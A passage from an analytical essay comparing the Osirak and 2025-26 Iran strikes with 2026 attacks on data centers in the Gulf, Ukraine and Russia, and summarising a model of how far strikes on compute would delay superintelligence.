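Saddam Hussein responded by expanding the program and hiding it. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been imprisoned since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel in future without a deterrent.

Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. That is over 17 times the staff and 25 times the money, although the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives only a tenfold increase in both. Reiter took the figures from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi physicist. Hamza's reliability is doubtful, since a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him came to think he exaggerated his experiences, and Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar. The growth was clearly large, but the exact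 figures are uncertain.

The starting point is also in dispute. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used new Iraqi sources to write a history of the program, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. In a 2010 article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*, she wrote that Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons before June 1981, but had all three by September. Reiter's 400 scientists may therefore have been working on Iraq's nuclear research in general.

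Hamza, however, says Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb as early as December 1979. If so, the attack gave an existing ambition more money and urgency.

Iraq dispersed and disguised the new program to protect it. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to hide heat sources from reconnaissance and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion, so that the rest of the structure could be repaired quickly. On Jafar's advice, Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere.

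Hiding the nuclear work made it harder to do. France declined to rebuild the reactor, and Iraq turned mainly to enriching uranium. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, an official American investigation, which attributes this shift to the loss of Osirak. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium, and plans for a thousand. Jafar thought Iraq would have enough material for a bomb in 1993 or 1994.

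After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq faced a likely war with the United States and began a crash program to turn its existing reactor fuel into a bomb. It planned to enrich 14 kilograms of fuel to bomb grade in about 50 centrifuges and combine it with the 12 kilograms from France. Some UN inspectors later thought this could have produced a device by mid-1991, but Reiter doubts it, because Iraq had yet to build the centrifuges or finish the bomb's design. American-led forces attacked in January 1991. This was the closest Iraq came to use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but the pressure was to finish a weapon sooner, and Iraq had nothing it could fire to save the program.

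The strike on Osirak destroyed a research reactor and may have delayed Iraq's nuclear program, but it left Iraq's armed forces as strong as before. Saddam treated the attack as proof that Iraq was insecure without a bomb, and that conclusion mattered more than the loss of the reactor.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's program was far more advanced than Iraq's. Israel began bombing it on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined before the campaign ended twelve days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well were destroyed or badly damaged.

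A much wider war followed, which Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) dates to February 28, 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. The two sides reached a ceasefire on April 8, and on June 18 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. But by late July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) was describing American strikes and increasingly deadly exchanges.

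Officials disagreed from the start about how far the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, put the delay at a few months. A week later the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at many years, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

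Assessments differ on how far the second war set back Iran's nuclear program. In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, Ben-Yishai (2026) estimated the delay at three to five years. In August, ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), a Hebrew article on five months of war, quoted experts who thought Iran could still make a bomb in less than a year.

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. A country might restart a few centrifuges in months and make one crude bomb within a year, yet need five years to rebuild its nuclear industry. The two Pentagon estimates are harder to reconcile. The first was a hurried judgement made within days of the bombing, and the second came from a government that had already declared the strikes a success.

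### Where the uranium went

The answer depends heavily on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Most enrichment work comes in the early stages, so uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had well over nine-tenths of the work needed for a bomb. On the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish how much there is or where it is.

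Most of the uranium lies underground, according to the best public estimate. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, which estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may remain at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy vehicles. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranian personnel can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

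Iran would need only a small plant with working centrifuges to finish the enrichment. This is why the IAEA is worried about another site at Isfahan, where, according to Reuters, Iran declared a new enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

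Iran also kept much of its expertise. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but the program had trained people for decades. In Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, claims that domestic expertise will be enough to rebuild the damaged sites. Eslami has an interest in saying so, and Press TV is state-owned. However, Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Ynetnews, also thinks the capability is "largely still there".

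### What Iran did with its program

Iran had good reason to expect another attack after June 2025, but it did not strike first in the eight months before that attack came. One possible reason, under the adapted version of Ellsberg's rule, is that an Iranian first strike would have saved very little. The American bombers that hit Fordo in 2025 had flown from Missouri, far beyond the range of Iran's missiles.

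Iran hid what it could of its nuclear program and used what was left to bargain. In July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In June 2026, AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Tehran would admit inspectors only after a final deal. Iran has also refused to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of a deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Uncertainty about the uranium gives Iran bargaining power but also gives its enemies a reason to attack again.

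The stalemate continued into December 2026. Talks on a final agreement had missed their August deadline, and in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On December 7 Eslami said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, that Iran was not considering admitting them to the damaged sites, and that the supreme leader had not authorized nuclear talks with the United States. President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

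Destroying centrifuges delayed Iran's nuclear program, but Iran became less safe mostly because the attacks also damaged its air defenses, missile program and arms industry, all of which Ben-Yishai lists among Israel's gains. The nuclear program may have given Iran some protection, since an enemy had to consider that an attack might push it to build a bomb, but any such protection had failed by June 2025.

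### Do strikes delay a program or strengthen the will behind it?

A strike can do both, and a little arithmetic shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a program needs R more years of work at its present pace. An attack adds D years of work, and the owner responds by working k times as fast. The weapon then takes (R + D)/k years, so the attack delays it only if

k < 1 + D/R

If a program is four years from a bomb and an attack sets it back another four, the owner has to more than double the pace of work to finish sooner than it would have without the attack.

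Tamsett thinks D was large for Iraq because losing the reactor forced it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. That route posed many scientific and engineering problems, and Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter thinks D was close to zero, since Osirak would probably never have supplied enough plutonium for a bomb. He also argues that Iraq had not yet solved basic problems of bomb design, which it would have faced with either material. On this view, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

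Braut-Hegghammer's findings imply that both D and k were large. The attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder route, but it also gave the project money, staff and a clear order from Iraq's leadership. She finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, despite gross inefficiencies. Because of those inefficiencies, k can't be inferred directly from the staff figures, as if a program with 17 times as many scientists worked 17 times as fast.

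In August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the Osirak raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The CIA judged in 1983 that the setback was significant and that Iraq's long-range ambitions were probably unchanged.

Even a short delay can be decisive if something else ends the program in the meantime. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991, and the Gulf War and the inspections after it ended the program. This is a good argument for delay in general, but it depends on Tamsett being right about D. It also depends on luck, because Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait.

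In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the program has advanced. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state partway to making its own nuclear fuel could give up or rebuild. A state that has mastered the process can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in rebuilding, so an attack may speed up its work on a bomb. Syria fits the first group, because it is not known to have rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iraq fits less well, because by her account it had no dedicated weapons program in 1981, yet it became more determined after the attack.

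In 2011 she warned that an attack on Iran could lead it to get a bomb sooner. Eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran is not known to have built one. This counts against the idea that a strike quickly leads to a bomb, but repeated bombing may have suppressed a rush to build one that a single raid would have provoked. It is also early to judge, since the world learned how far Iraq had got only after the 1991 war. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, American intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, but a government can refuse concessions without deciding to build a bomb.

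Few people on either side of this debate think a limited strike ends a determined program. The two sides disagree about how long the delay lasts and whether the attacker can use it to reach a settlement. History can't give a general answer because there are so few cases and attackers chose programs that already worried them.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nuclear weapons depend on a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. Stored enriched uranium, like a trained model's weights, preserves work the owner has already done. But Iran can't copy uranium, so it must enrich more to replace each kilogram it loses. If inspectors can get in, an attacker has a rough measure of success. An attacker who destroys a data center has no equivalent measure, because a copy of the weights may exist elsewhere.

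These nuclear programs also had almost no commercial output. Whether Iraq rebuilt depended on Saddam's determination and on foreign suppliers, which is why the debate over Osirak focuses so much on political will. A company that loses a data center has paying customers, so it has a reason to rebuild even if its government has no interest in a race. The attack also harms those customers, as happened when Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf in 2026.

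## Data centers struck in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026

In 2026, commercial data centers became regular targets in two wars. Iran attacked Amazon sites in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental damage of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centers were already among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022, but the 2026 attacks were more frequent, and some hit sites that a large part of a country's internet services depended on.

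After the first strikes, owners and governments within range knew that more might follow. They could move their work, protect their buildings, hit back, or try to destroy the enemy's weapons before the next attack. Pressure to strike first would lead them to choose the last option.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's first attack came on March 1, a day after Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. It hit data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that rents computing power and storage to other organisations. AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into *availability zones*. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the rest. Customers who want protection keep copies of their data in several zones or in another region.

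At first AWS confirmed only that "objects" had struck one of its zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media. Around 60 services failed. Late on March 2 the company said that drones had directly struck two data centers in the UAE, and that another drone had landed near a data center in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026).

Much of the harm came after the explosions. AWS said that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that in some cases water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Servers that the blast missed could still lose power or get soaked, which helps explain how a drone with a fairly small warhead can close a very large building.

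Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a long recovery. Iran attacked Bahrain again on July 21. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes satellite images that show extensive damage to the AWS site there.

On September 15, more than six months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not restore anything its customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Bahrain was worse off, with the whole AWS region effectively offline. The damage covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Some of the damage may date from July, because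 AWS had reported only a near miss in Bahrain in March.

Most customers were working again by September, after restoring backups in other AWS regions or copying data there while they could still reach it. Customers who kept their only copy in the affected data centers lost access to it, apparently for good.

AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has given no date for reopening. It has told clients to move out (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Iran could hit a rebuilt site as easily as the old one, which gives Amazon a reason to wait until the war ends. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026.

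### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened a much larger target, Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The original plan covered ten square miles. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a September Reuters report that the UAE was reviewing the project after the Iranian attacks. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

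If the UAE shrinks or moves the campus, Iran will have delayed some of the compute meant for leading AI companies without hitting any of it. This is the closest the attacks of 2026 have come so far to affecting a frontier AI developer.

Data centers are hard to protect. Martin contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States was able to move out of Britain in October 2026, much as Strategic Air Command once pulled its bombers back from exposed bases. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centers are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. The UAE is considering underground data centers, which would help, but their power lines and cooling systems would still have to connect to the surface.

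Insurance is becoming more expensive, and some owners can't get it at all. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were having second thoughts about their projects. Even a fully insured company still has to wait for new chips and a new building, and if it is racing competitors, the delay may be a greater loss than the money.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

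Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

Many of the targets were modest. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026) reported that strikes on Kyiv on the night of September 23 damaged equipment at the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes attacks over the next few days on two data centers in ordinary office buildings. One belonged to the telecommunications company Datagroup, whose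 services kept running from backup sites. The other belonged to Cosmonova, which had to shut it down, and several television channels went off the air.

The strikes disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). They also killed at least three people in Kyiv on September 25.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

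Ukraine replied in October by attacking Yandex, which provides Russians with search, maps, email, taxis and cloud computing. In four days, Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's five data centers in Russia.

The first Yandex data center struck was at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8. It housed two of the company's supercomputers and stopped working completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that Yandex moved the work to its other sites. But the company warned customers that they might not be able to start anything new in its cloud, and advised them to move their work elsewhere. Traffic on its network fell to about 70 percent of normal.

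The next day, drones disabled several modules of a data center in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. Yandex said it was very difficult to predict when the equipment would work again, and its shares fell about 4 percent, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). On October 11 a third strike took the data center near Vladimir, east of Moscow, completely offline.

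Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Full recovery will likely take months, according to the headline of Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*.

Yandex has three supercomputers, all at the sites that Ukraine struck, and they may take longer to replace than the buildings. All three run on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have difficulty replacing. Amazon can order new equipment for the Gulf, so its delay depends mostly on the war. Yandex also has to find a way around restrictions on the supply of advanced chips, so the same physical damage could delay it much longer.

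It is unclear how many of the A100s the drones destroyed. A data center can lose power and go offline while many of its chips survive, and Yandex may be able to move the surviving chips to another building.

On October 14, Ukrainian drones struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo, a city on the Volga. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) gives the planned cost as 122.2 billion rubles, or about $1.4 billion. Construction had begun in 2021 and was due to finish in 2030. Photographs suggest the attack damaged the building, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The strikes on the city killed one person.

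A senior Sberbank executive said that all the bank's services were working normally, but Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026) describes a sharp rise that day in reports of payment and online banking failures in several regions. The failures may be unconnected to the attack, because the building was unfinished and probably not running the bank's payments. Like Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the site was valuable for what it would do later.

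Russia's two main AI developers are Yandex, which makes YandexGPT, and Sberbank, which makes GigaChat. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presents the attacks as a setback for Russian AI, and Martin agrees that they will probably slow it down. He expects almost no effect on the global race because Russia was already far behind. One Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia trailed the United States and China by up to three to five years.

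### Why backups worked for some owners and not for others

Datagroup lost a site in September without losing its services, while Yandex's services failed across Russia. Spare capacity explains part of the difference. A company with five equal data centers, each 80 percent busy, has enough work to fill four. If it loses one site, the other four can carry everything but have no room for new work. If it loses half its capacity, it has the equivalent of two and a half sites left, and more than a third of the work has to stop.

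These numbers are invented, but something similar happened to Yandex. After the first strike, it could move its existing work but warned that new capacity might be limited. After the third, The Moscow Times estimated that half of Yandex's data centers were out of action, which is about right if Kaluga counts as partly lost.

Engineers also tend to design backup systems as if failures were independent. If three zones each had a one percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all three would then be one in a million. Independence is a reasonable assumption for burst pipes, but an enemy who has hit one zone is likely to try the next. AWS lost several zones in Bahrain, and Yandex lost capacity in Kaluga the day after it moved work out of Sasovo. The AWS customers who recovered had copies in other regions, which were mostly outside the war.

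An AI developer could protect its model weights in the same way, but finding somewhere else to train would be much harder. A website can run in almost any data center with free machines, while a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips close together, and few owners keep that many idle. Yandex's three supercomputers were all within reach of the same drones, so they could not serve as backups for each other.

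On October 19 a Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at one of Datagroup's data centers, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

### Retaliation in kind

Governments retaliated in kind in both wars. The United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes in the Gulf, according to CNN. Ukraine described its attacks on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

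Ukraine responded about three weeks after the Russian campaign intensified. It lost nothing by waiting, because Yandex's data centers had not moved and the Russian strikes had not destroyed the drones Ukraine would use. A country with exposed bombers in the 1950s could not have waited like this, because an enemy strike could have destroyed the bombers it needed to respond.

Retaliation did not stop the attacks. Russia destroyed Datagroup's site eight days after the last of the three Yandex strikes, and Iran was still threatening Gulf data centers in October. Russia might have hit more sites if Ukraine had done nothing, but there is no sign in either conflict that retaliation persuaded the other side to leave data centers alone.

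In *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, Benson (2026) describes the strikes as part of a wider Ukrainian campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's largest businesses. Ukraine might have attacked Yandex eventually anyway. On the day of the Sberbank strike, the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point asked on social media whether anyone had really thought the strikes would stop with Yandex.

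Russia may also have had more to lose from the exchange. It had been hitting fairly small facilities, some of them in office buildings, and Ukraine responded by attacking a few large sites that much of Russia relied on. Ukraine therefore had reason to continue the exchange, although it had not started it. Karl Mueller warned about this kind of unequal exchange in the RAND collection.

### Did fear of losing compute lead anyone to strike early?

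The attackers gave other reasons for the strikes. Russia's Defense Ministry said that two of the companies it hit in Kyiv had been providing Ukrainian forces with high-speed internet (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026).

| Attack | Reason the attacker gave | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iran on AWS in the UAE and Bahrain, March | Amazon supports the US military | Haranas |
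| Iran on AWS in Bahrain, July | Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence | CNN |
| Ukraine on Yandex, October | Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers | Benson |

A state that had attacked to save its own data centers would probably have said so, since self-defence is easier to justify than an attack on a cloud company. Governments do not always give their real reasons, but the timing of these strikes also fits the stated ones. Iran struck the day after the bombing of Tehran, and Ukraine struck Yandex after weeks of attacks on Kyiv.

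The owners' precautions were all defensive. AWS customers moved their data, the UAE reviewed its plans, and Sberbank's finance chief told the Russian state outlet RT in late October that the bank was taking every measure to protect its data centers from drones.

The absence of early strikes is more informative than it may seem, because in one respect these wars made them easier. In the adapted version of Ellsberg's rule, the main brake on striking first is W, the cost of war. A country already at war pays that cost whatever it does about its data centers, so W drops out of the comparison. Waiting then costs pL on average and striking costs (1 − f)L, where p is the chance of an attack on the data centers, L is the loss from such an attack, and f is the share of that loss that striking first would avert. Striking is the better choice when

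p > 1 − f

By late September, p was close to 1 for Ukraine, so a first strike with no other drawbacks would have made sense even if it saved only a small part of the loss. But attacking Yandex could not destroy the drones and missiles that Russia was firing at Kyiv, so f was close to zero for such an attack. To raise f, Ukraine would have had to destroy the launchers. It had far more urgent reasons to do that than protecting its data centers, and if it struck a launch site, outsiders could not tell whether concern for compute had played any part.

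These strikes are weak evidence because they took place in wars already under way, where the larger motives for fighting make smaller ones hard to detect. They also don't test the decision that nuclear strategists worried about most, whether to start a war during a crisis, because none of these governments had to choose between protecting its data centers and staying at peace.

The value of the targets also limits what these attacks can show. They were mostly commercial cloud sites, and none belonged to a leading AI developer's frontier program. Losing them cost money and caused a great deal of inconvenience, but no government believed that its survival depended on them, so L was small compared with the other losses from the war. The attacks are better evidence about f, which depends on weapons and geography, than about how a government would behave if it thought a single campus would decide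 the balance of power.

The strikes also provide little evidence about preventive attacks on AI. Iran was trying to hurt the American military and the Gulf economies, and Ukraine was trying to hurt Russian business. Neither said it aimed to slow a rival's AI research, though Ukraine probably did slow Russia's.

The attacks may still make a future strike on an AI campus more likely by making data centers seem like normal targets. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects all sides to attack them from now on, including in conflicts short of war. In one possible case, someone reportedly tried to set fire to a data center on October 18 in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, a NATO member that is not at war. CEOBS notes claims that Russia ordered the attack, though the more likely target was Starlink satellite internet equipment.

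## A model of how long strikes on compute would delay AI

No country has yet bombed a leading AI developer's main data centers, so estimates of the delay have to come from models. A 2026 study that simulates strikes on compute in the United States and China concludes that even extensive attacks would probably delay superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by roughly one to five years. A victim that kept trying to build it would eventually succeed.

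### How the study measures delay

A developer can get a better model by doing more computation or by using better methods. *Effective compute* puts both on one scale. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from an AI safety research group, uses a definition from the research group Epoch AI. A better method counts as the increase in scale that would have produced the same improvement without it. A method that halves the computation needed for a given performance therefore doubles effective compute:

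effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Bombing data centers reduces the hardware available for AI but does not undo algorithmic progress that researchers have already made. The study forecasts that hardware will grow by no more than about a thousandfold by 2030, and that better algorithms will supply the rest of the growth in effective compute.

The simulation starts with a target, the effective compute needed to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. It takes these milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other inputs are:

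- a forecast of global AI compute by Romeo Dean
- Epoch AI's data on large clusters of chips, which the author used to estimate the American share of compute and how it is spread across sites
- separate estimates of China's share, about 14 percent of the world's compute, which the author lowered to 9 percent by the time of the strike because he expected tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access
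- the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which more compute leads to better algorithms because researchers can run more experiments and use more AI systems to design and test them

The simulation runs once without an attack and once with one. The delay is the difference between the dates on which the country reaches the target in the two runs. If the country would have trained a superintelligence in March 2031 and the attack pushes that to March 2033, the delay is two years.

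### Four kinds of attack

In the simulation, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute has very little effect on when it reaches superintelligence. The country adds more compute each year than it did the year before, so the new chips soon outnumber the ones it lost. This suggests that an attacker would cause little delay by hitting only the few dozen very large sites that hold most AI compute.

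The largest delay from attacking the factories that make and package advanced chips is nearly ten times the largest delay from attacking data centers alone. There are fewer than about ten of the most advanced factories, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. But the attack has to come early, because by the time AI systems are clearly powerful, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

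Hitting data centers and factories together does not increase the maximum delay much, but the attack stays effective later into development. With fewer chips left, the defender depends more on new ones, so losing the factories matters for longer.

In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys the factories and 90 percent of existing compute, then destroys 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month. This causes much longer delays, because losing a chip slows a research program more when it has fewer left.

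Suppose a country's compute triples every year, from 100 units now to 300 in one year, 900 in two and 2,700 in three. The table shows how many months each of the four attacks would put the country behind its original schedule for compute. This assumes that hitting factories removes nine-tenths of new supply for all three years.

| What the attacker destroys | Right after the attack | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
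|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths of existing compute | 25 | 4 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Factories | 0 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both, plus nine-tenths of new compute as it arrives | 25 | 35 | 43 | 47 |

In the first row, the country's compute falls to 10 units, but it still adds 200 in the next year and 600 the year after. After three years it has 2,610 units instead of 2,700. These invented figures count only chips. The study's delays also depend on software progress, which continues on whatever compute survives.

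The author conservatively estimates that the attacker would need to hit several dozen sites across the data centers and the supply chain. A single site may have several buildings or grid connections that must be hit separately.

### Why late attacks buy less time

None of the study's scenarios produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. In a related run, the author cut the leading company's present and future compute by 90 percent and also attacked the chip supply. An early attack of this kind delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years in both countries, outside the study's general range of one to five years. The delay shrank to about six months as the attack approached the date when training would have finished.

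The main reason is that an intelligence explosion would make effective compute grow much faster. Redwood Research's essay gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research, if the company goes as fast as it can. At that rate, effective compute would grow tenfold about every two months, so losing nine-tenths of its compute would set the company back about two months. The true delay would be longer because the company would also have less compute for research.

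Early strikes need fewer targets and cause longer delays, but at that stage there is little evidence that would persuade a government to bomb a nuclear power over AI. Once the evidence is strong, strikes cause much shorter delays.

### Giving the surviving compute to one project

The defender can also respond by changing who uses its remaining chips. Normally, several companies share a country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. In one modelled scenario, the government takes nine-tenths of both the surviving compute and any built later, and gives it to the leading company to use only for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories.

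Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37 percent of that for its customers, the study's starting figure. This leaves it about 16 percent of the national total for research. If an attack destroys nine-tenths of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, the company has 9 percent of the original national total for research, a loss of a little over two-fifths. Under these assumptions, an attack that destroyed less than about 82 percent of national compute would leave the leading project with more research compute than before.

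An attack on the chip supply alone could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop. The author suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, might frighten the US government into giving the leading American company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

The real gain would probably be smaller. Chips in scattered data centers are harder to use for one large training run, and a company that stops serving customers loses the revenue that helped pay for its chips. A government that has already pooled the country's compute because it fears losing the race also has no such reserve to draw on after an attack.

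### Would the victim really rebuild?

The study assumes that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. It acknowledges that investors and insurers may be unwilling to pay for expensive new data centers that could also be attacked, in which case the government would have to. AWS has been slow to reopen its damaged sites in the Gulf, but those sites are commercial and still within Iran's range. A government that believed its survival was at stake would have a stronger reason to pay.

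*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a large American data center takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips. OpenAI had the first phase of its campus in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. The quick recovery in the simulation therefore depends on data centers already under construction when the attack comes. An attacker could hit those too, as Ukraine struck Sberbank's unfinished site.

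The result also depends on compute continuing to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth may slow, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will want returns from each stage before paying for the next. Slower growth makes lost compute harder to replace. If the country in the table were increasing its compute by 50% a year, losing 90% of its existing stock would leave it about nine months behind after three years, compared with less than one month if it were tripling its compute each year.

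### Would software keep improving?

The author also assumes that researchers will keep finding better algorithms with the compute they have left. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to doubt this. An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and they derive that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. If that is right, an attack that stopped compute from growing would eventually stop progress in software too. However, they assume that a runaway software explosion cannot happen, so their model cannot show whether one would continue after an attack.

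The length of the delay depends heavily on whether researchers can discover important algorithms in small experiments. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that some improvements may show their value only at large scale. If so, a program that had lost its biggest clusters might struggle to find these improvements, and strikes would cause longer delays than the study estimates.

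*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by contrast, predicts that developers will eventually be able to advance AI without big data centers, as algorithms and chips improve and they learn to spread training across many places. Attacks on large sites would then lose most of their effect. Both claims could be true if large clusters are essential for the next few years and less important later.

The study also leaves out attacks on staff. Killing or frightening away leading researchers might cause a longer delay than destroying only chips, particularly while people still do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, losing staff would matter less, because copies of the systems can keep working on any surviving compute. Iran's nuclear program kept much of its expertise after leading scientists were killed, though a program that depended on a few exceptional people might be more fragile.

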